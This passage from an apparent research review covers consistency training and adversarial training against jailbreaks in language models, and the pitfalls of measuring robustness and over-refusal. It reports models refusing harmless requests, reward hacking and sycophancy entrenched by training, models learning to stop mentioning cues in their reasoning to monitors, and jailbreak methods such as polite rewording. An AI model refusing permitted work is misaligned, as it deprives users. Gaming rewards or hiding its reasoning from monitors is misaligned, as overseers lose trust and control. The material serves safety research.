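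BCT eliminated the extra compliance that prefilling caused, whereas training on the internal losses had almost no effect. The prefilled words come after the prompt, and the model reads from left to right, so its hidden states over the prompt are the same with and without them, leaving nothing for those losses to correct. Training on other data can still help. Matching feed-forward values on sycophancy prompts lowered the extra compliance in Gemma 3 27B from 52 to 34 percentage points.

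Gemma models produce outbursts resembling distress when users repeatedly reject their answers. BCT also worked better against these outbursts, while internal matching made them worse. Gautam and colleagues conclude that internal matching suits faults caused by text around a request, while BCT suits faults that develop during a response.

Training against one fault can worsen another. After BCT on the repeated-rejection conversations, the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

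Their results also conflict with the earlier ones. BCT on jailbreak data left the ClearHarm success rate on Gemma 3 27B almost unchanged, at 49% before training and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. The different starting rates suggest that the attack prompts or judging differed, but they don't explain why only the earlier group saw a large benefit. BCT's effect on jailbreaks may therefore depend heavily on how developers build the training pairs.

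### Whether consistency training entrenches faults

A penalty on changes in the output cannot correct a model that already complies with the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested whether training for consistency can make existing faults worse. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
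- Emergent misalignment means broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading clue, such as a restaurant review's mention of ambience.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

The researchers then had the faulty model produce its own training targets, trained it on them, and measured the fault again. They excluded models that had not developed the fault in the first stage. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common and, in brackets, the average change in its rate in percentage points. Each cell covers 20 runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

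| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Consistency training greatly reduced two faults, but ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT made it worse in 13, which could be chance. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on spurious correlation. The study also covered five methods that build training data by scoring, filtering or revising the model's own answers. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of runs.

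The increase in sycophancy depended on the starting model. In a comparison using Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Developers of chat models usually start from instruction-tuned ones.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. As evidence, they compared answers from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, which diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison measures how two models differ, not how one model's answers change when its prompt does, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

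In a control experiment, models trained on their own most probable answers, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy hardly changed. Some of the benefit therefore comes from self-training in general, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from what the consistency methods add. The control matches the five data-building methods more closely than it does ACT or BCT.

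In the study, consistency training also raised the models' average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how fully an answer meets a harmful request, from 0.003 to 0.113. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs. It could rise because a model refuses less or because it gives more competent answers. Either way, developers would need to repeat their safety tests after this kind of training.

### Filtering the clean answers

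The main reply to this objection is that developers can choose what the model learns to repeat. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the clean response was already safe, because the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani explain the conflict between the two sycophancy results in the same way. Before training, the models in the earlier study usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, while the models in their own study often showed the fault even on clean prompts.

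That explanation needs more detail. In the paper's example of a sycophancy pair, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no opinion for the model to agree with, so it is unclear how often an answer could be sycophantic. Repeating the experiment with only correct answers to the clean prompts would show whether filtering prevents the increase.

Filtering also weakens one of the method's advantages, that it needs few labels. Checking answers to jailbreaks is fairly easy, since the developer only has to know that the request is harmful and that the model refused it. Checking for subtler faults requires someone to judge each answer. Africa and Mani recommend first using ordinary supervised training or human feedback to reduce sycophancy, which fits their finding that instruction-tuned models were largely protected.

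### Hidden influence and rate matching

Even when the clean answer is correct, BCT can have an unwanted effect on a model that reasons in writing. The clean prompt does not contain the added cue, so the clean answer never mentions it. Training the model to reproduce that answer therefore discourages it from mentioning the cue as well as from following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model might learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which would make its reasoning less useful to people monitoring it (*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*).

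They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong answer. They then measured how often the models' responses mentioned a cue that had switched them to the wrong answer on harder questions. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, for the trained cue and on average for five other kinds of cue. A control trained on two copies of the clean prompt did not, so the reduction came from the consistency objective and not from fine-tuning itself.

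Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model writes many responses to each prompt. Let $p$ be the share that show the behaviour on the clean prompt and $p'$ the share on the altered one. Reinforcement learning gives each response to the altered prompt the reward

$$r_i = -(p' - p)(T_i - p')$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if response $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model picks the suggested wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that picks it gets $-0.35 \times 0.60 = -0.21$, and one that does not gets $-0.35 \times (-0.40) = +0.14$. Once the two rates are equal, all rewards are zero. The written reasoning does not enter the formula, so the model can still mention the cue.

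The TRADES penalty, by contrast, grows with any change in the output distribution, including harmless changes of wording. Rate matching does not penalise such rewording, but it controls only the behaviour that the developer thought to measure.

On the trained cue, BCT reduced switches to the wrong answer more than rate matching did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching significantly reduced the average switch rate with GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often. Imran and colleagues caution that rewards based only on final answers can still change a model's reasoning indirectly.

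Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT. It required 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all.

Imran and colleagues have not yet tested the method on jailbreaks, and the model would learn nothing from a jailbreak that always works. In that case, $p'$ and every $T_i$ are 1, so every response gets a reward of zero. BCT can still train on such a prompt because it uses the refusal of the clean prompt as its target. A developer using rate matching would have to choose jailbreaks that the model sometimes resists, or train with BCT first so that the model sometimes refuses.

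## How robustness and accuracy are measured

Researchers often claim that a defence makes a model more robust without loss of accuracy. To support that claim, they have to compare the trained model with the original both under attack and in ordinary use, with the same settings each time. Both comparisons are needed because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, even though it is useless.

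### Knowledge, conversation and refusals

For a chat model, "accuracy" can mean performance on at least three kinds of test. Knowledge tests, such as MMLU and ARC (school science questions), are multiple-choice. In conversation tests, such as MT-Bench, another model grades written answers. Over-refusal tests, such as HARMLESS and XSTest, count how many harmless requests the model answers. *MIXAT* reports results on all three for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and they differ widely. The MT-Bench scores are out of 100, and the other figures are percentages.

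| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | HARMLESS answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.4 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 79.7 | 72.4 | 92.5 | 42.0 |
| MixAT | 80.7 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 47.2 |

CAT lowered the MMLU score by only 1.4 points, but it lowered the MT-Bench score by 13 points and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The two over-refusal tests, XSTest and HARMLESS, also give different results. Many XSTest requests resemble harmful ones, while HARMLESS mostly contains everyday requests, such as how to bake a chocolate cake. Refusals and poor answers both lower the MT-Bench score, so a drop could come from either or both.

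Averaging these measures can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues average MMLU, two ARC scores and HARMLESS into one utility figure. One Llama 3 model answered only 65% of harmless requests after training with WARDEN but still averaged 74.8, compared with 83.6 for CAT alone.

### How the chat template hid refusals

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The software behind a chat service adds these markers to every message. The standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave them out, so the model receives each question as plain text to continue.

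Xhonneux and colleagues found that researchers had been testing safety with the chat template and usefulness without it. A model could therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on MMLU. This setup is unrealistic because a chat service cannot switch the template off for harmless requests. ARC is even less likely to reveal refusals. It only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model that would refuse still gets a score.

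The R2D2 model is the clearest example. It scored 61.7 on MMLU without the template, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3, but answered only 17 of 40 plainly harmless requests when the template was used.

Dékány and colleagues later ran the knowledge tests both ways, and their results for Zephyr-based models confirm the problem. The scores are percentages.

| Model | MMLU, no template | MMLU, template | ARC-Challenge, no template | ARC-Challenge, template |
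|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 56.2 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 43.9 |
| MixAT | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 51.5 |

R2D2 scores 0.1 points below Zephyr on MMLU without the template and 7.8 points below with it. The template also increases CAT's drop on the harder ARC questions, from 4.1 points to 7.0. Because the template can lower the original model's score too, a fair comparison uses the same format for both models.

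### Commands and polite questions

Wording caused a second problem. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and R2D2 had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but complied with a polite one.

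The researchers built two small tests of when models refuse requests. HARMLESS contains 40 harmless requests written as commands, such as describing the climate of a northern region or explaining how to kill (stop) a Linux process. The researchers ran it with the chat template and counted refusals by hand. PoliteHarmBench rewords HarmBench's harmful requests politely. The researchers also counted how many of 5,700 MMLU questions each model refused with the chat template on.

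| Model | HARMLESS answered | MMLU questions refused | Polite harmful requests, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Gemma, CAT | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Gemma, CAPO | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 97.5% | 0 | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65% | 20 | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90% | 2 | 0% |
| Mistral | 100% | 0 | 42.5% |
| Mistral, CAT | 100% | 20 | 15% |
| Zephyr | 100% | 0 | 52.5% |
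| Zephyr, CAT | 99% | 217 | 0% |
| Zephyr-based R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 12.5% |

Llama 2 answered 97.5% of the 40 requests in HARMLESS before CAT and 95% after it. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the 99% reported for Zephyr must be an error. The released model scored 97.5% in two later tests.

R2D2 refused 57.5% of the harmless commands but only 5.4% of the MMLU questions, although both tests used the template. Its over-refusal therefore depended heavily on wording, and using the template for MMLU would have revealed only a small part of it. CAT on Zephyr passed the HARMLESS test but refused 3.8% of the MMLU questions, not far below R2D2's rate.

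The polite test gives less support to the idea that politeness defeats R2D2. Only 12.5% of the reworded requests succeeded against R2D2, compared with 52.5% against Zephyr, and CAT on Mistral did slightly worse than R2D2. The true rates may be higher because the researchers found several harmful answers that the automatic classifier had marked as safe.

Results changed more when Dékány and colleagues took harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench. PAIR's success rate rose from 7.5% to 87.5% against R2D2 and fell from 42.5% to 0% against the released CAT model, so the ranking of the two models on this attack depended on which 40 requests the researchers chose. Wording may partly explain the change, since XSTest consists mostly of questions and HarmBench mostly of commands.

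### Precision, adapter strength and temperature

MixAT's audit also covered other settings that a developer might change after training, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The audit compared models trained and tested with 4-bit weights, models quantised only for testing, and models never quantised. Each figure is the percentage of 40 requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

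| Method on Zephyr | 4-bit training and testing | 4-bit testing only | No 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 67.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

*MIXAT* concludes that quantisation slightly improves robustness and lowers capability. The last two columns use the same trained weights and differ by one request for CAT and three for MixAT. CAT's first two columns differ by more, but they come from separate training runs, so chance may explain some of the gap. Most published results for CAT and MixAT come from 4-bit models, so an uncompressed version could be somewhat easier to attack.

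Dékány and colleagues scaled the LoRA weights of MixAT and CAT and found that attack success fell faster for MixAT as the scale increased. A fair comparison of two methods should cover a range of scales, because the released version of each may strike a different balance between robustness and accuracy.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from their Llama 3 model at several temperatures. As temperature rose, the average success rate of the GCG attack hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful increased.

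To see how both can be true, suppose that 10% of answers are harmful on average. If one prompt in ten always succeeds and the others never do, ten attempts at each break 10% of the requests. If every prompt has a 10% chance on each attempt, ten attempts break $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A test at temperature zero cannot distinguish these cases. The audit tested temperature only on MixAT's own model, so it does not show whether CAT or R2D2 behaves the same way.

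### How much the results vary by chance

Suppose an attack fails on all $n$ requests in a test. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 7.2% for 40 requests, 3.0% for 100 and 1.2% for 240. An attack that works one time in 14 could therefore still produce a result of 0% on 40 requests.

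On the first 40 requests, none of five attack types succeeded against Zephyr trained with MixAT. When Dékány and colleagues ran the same attack types on 240 requests, at least one succeeded on 6.7% of them. They consider the smaller set a good substitute because the ranking of the models did not change. Using the smaller set is reasonable for comparing CAT with MixAT, whose attack success rates on the larger set were 56.2% and 6.7%, but not for claiming that a model is completely robust.

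The formula also assumes a random sample, but both CAT's and MixAT's tests used the first 40 suitable requests in the list. It does not account for kinds of request that the list leaves out.

Small differences between two models also need care, because they can arise by chance. When both models are tested on the same requests, only the requests on which their results differ help to separate them. If the models are equally robust, each of these requests is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all of them favour the same model is 6.25% with five such requests and 3.1% with six. Six requests are 15% of a 40-request test, so a gap smaller than 15 percentage points in such a test cannot reach the usual 5% significance threshold, even if every difference favours the same model. Many gaps between variants of these methods are smaller than that.

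Attacks such as PAIR are random, so their success rates can vary between runs. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times on the same 40 requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr. It succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of them. If chance acted on each request separately, the standard deviation would be at most about 6.5 points, but it was 19.1, so some runs were evidently stronger than others overall. The results varied much less for the undefended model and for MixAT. *MIXAT* reports the same pattern more generally for models that almost always fail or almost always resist.

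Results also vary between training runs. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed all had an overall attack success rate of 12.5%, but the models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A single run can therefore make a method look much better or worse at avoiding over-refusal than it usually is.

### Average success and the worst case

An average over attacks understates the danger, because an attacker needs only one method to work. *MIXAT* tested the released CAT version of Zephyr against seven attack types, including direct requests. Their success rates ranged from 2.5% to 42.5% and averaged 20%, but at least one type succeeded on 70% of requests.

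The share of requests broken by at least one of the seven attacks must be at least as high as the success rate of the best single attack, here 42.5%. It would have been 83% if the attacks had succeeded independently. The actual figure is lower because different attacks often break the same requests.

The "any attack" rate depends on how many attacks the researchers include, and adding one can only raise it. These rates are therefore comparable only when the list of attacks is the same. They also show the worst case only among the attacks tried, and someone may find a stronger attack.

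### Errors by automated judges

The choice of judge adds further error. Yi and colleagues, like Mazeika and colleagues, found the HarmBench classifier more reliable than matching stock refusal phrases. They also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which produced almost no false positives on plain requests but became much less accurate under attack, especially with attacks adapted to the model. A judge that works well on ordinary conversations may therefore fail on answers given under attack, which are the ones used to measure robustness.

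When Xhonneux and colleagues tested the in-context attack, they had to judge the answers by hand because some were so unlike human writing that they confused the classifier. *MIXAT* shows an example in which a model under combined attack repeats the same word over and over. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models used as judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness.

Allowing more attempts per request increases the effect of a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful. With one answer per request, a perfectly safe model would have a measured attack success rate of about 1%. With 100 answers per request, if any answer marked harmful counts as a success and the judge's errors are independent, the measured rate would be 63%. A person therefore needs to check the apparent successes in a test with many attempts, and also some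 of the apparent failures to find harmful answers the judge missed.

### Weak attacks and uninformative gradients

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. *MIXAT* shows how much it can matter whether the attack targets the defended model. PAIR prompts written against the original Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests to a version retrained with CAT. When PAIR could rewrite its prompts in response to the CAT model's answers, it succeeded on 55%.

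*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for testing defences on fixed collections of published jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. It describes this as worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. It recommends testing each defence with strong attacks adapted to it, and with human attackers.

A later attack on circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's hidden activations to interrupt harmful answers, supports the criticism. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler changed the original evaluation's embedding attack in three ways and reached a 100% success rate against both released models. The original test was clearly too weak to support its conclusion. However, circuit breakers do not use adversarial training, and the result does not carry over directly to typed prompts because an embedding attack requires access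 to the model's internals.

Gradient-based attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a damaging input exists but the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, so the search never finds it. For example, suppose a model with two possible outputs refuses with log-odds of 20. The slope of the loss on the refusal is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which rounds to zero in half precision. A search that tries to raise this loss stays where it started, and the model looks perfectly robust. At the same point, the log-probability of complying has a slope of almost 1 in magnitude, so a search that raises it instead would have a clear direction to follow.

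Xhonneux and colleagues ruled out unusable gradients in their own search by removing the limit on the perturbation. This check does not show that the search finds the worst perturbation within the limit, or that GCG finds the best suffix.

Attacks that need no gradients provide another check for gradient masking. BEAST builds a suffix by sampling tokens from the model, and in *MIXAT* it succeeded on 87.5% of requests to the original Zephyr but on none after CAT or MixAT. Masked gradients would not have stopped BEAST, so these models' resistance to suffixes appears to be real. For Llama 3 with circuit breakers, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* found a success rate of 3% for GCG, which uses gradients, and 56% for Best-of-N, which does not. This gap is a reason to doubt the GCG result, but it does not prove masking because the two attacks change prompts in different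 ways.

Researchers who want a convincing test would need to do the following:

- Run each attack against the defended model itself, and design at least one with full knowledge of the defence.
- Include attacks that use gradients, attacks that do not, and human attackers.
- Increase the number of steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising.
- Use the template, precision and temperature that users will have.
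- Test harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones.
- Report the number of requests, the spread between repeated runs and the rate at which any attack succeeds.

Defences also need to be compared at similar refusal rates, since a defence can look more robust by refusing more requests. To compare DAT, CAT and MixAT at the same level of helpfulness, Hu and colleagues varied the anchor strength and the number of search steps, then plotted resistance to inpainting against the share of XSTest requests answered. They found that DAT was more resistant across the range, though inpainting is also the attack that most resembles DAT's training data.

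### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have since tested CAT, and their results for the released Zephyr model differ mainly because they used different attacks. Dékány and colleagues matched the original success rate of 5% for GCG, and their three PAIR runs gave rates both above and below the original 10%. In 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues found 15% for GCG and an average of 5% over four attack types, whereas in *MIXAT* at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests. The 2026 tests did not include PAIR or other attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, which work best against CAT.

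A second comparison covers Llama 3 8B. The figures are the percentage of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, first in MixAT's 2025 test and then in the 2026 test by Hu and colleagues.

| Training | *MIXAT* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 88 |
| LAT | 40 (released), 67.5 (retrained) | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 15 | 77 |

The large increases for LAT and MixAT come from inpainting, which the earlier test did not include. No other attack in the later test succeeded against the LAT model on more than 15% of requests, or against MixAT on more than 4%. The later test confirms that these models resist familiar attacks, but it also shows that this resistance is little guarantee against a new one. Circuit breakers did no better, as at least one attack succeeded on 94% of requests. They had the highest XSTest score of any defence in that test, 67.2%,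 but their training data included XSTest, so the score does not measure how they treat new requests.

None of these tests is fully independent, because each comes from a paper that proposes a rival method and reports better results for it. Hu and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original CAT paper, changed CAT's loss and radius before using it as a baseline. Fu and Wang, who found large losses in conversation quality after CAT, were also testing their own method. The tests are still useful evidence of CAT's weaknesses, since several groups with different methods found that rewritten prompts often get past the trained models, which also refuse too much or converse less well.

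### Model size and deployment

The largest model in these tests of continuous adversarial training against jailbreaks has 32 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and said they lacked the computing power for models of 70 billion or more. Training is no longer the main obstacle at moderate sizes. *MIXAT* estimates that training the 32-billion-parameter model with its method took just over five hours on two processors and cost about $53.

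Testing can require more computation than training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dékány and colleagues estimated that GCG would need six days on one processor to attack 240 requests. Training the same model with MixAT took four hours on two processors of the same type, so this one attack would use 18 times as much processor time. This is why so many results are based on 40 requests. A thorough test of a larger model would take even more computation.

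The papers on CAT, MixAT, DAT and WARDEN all report experiments on openly available models, not on a commercial service. Whether any developer uses the method in a deployed system has not been checked. Checking would require searching developers' safety documentation, and even that could miss a company that uses such training without disclosing it.
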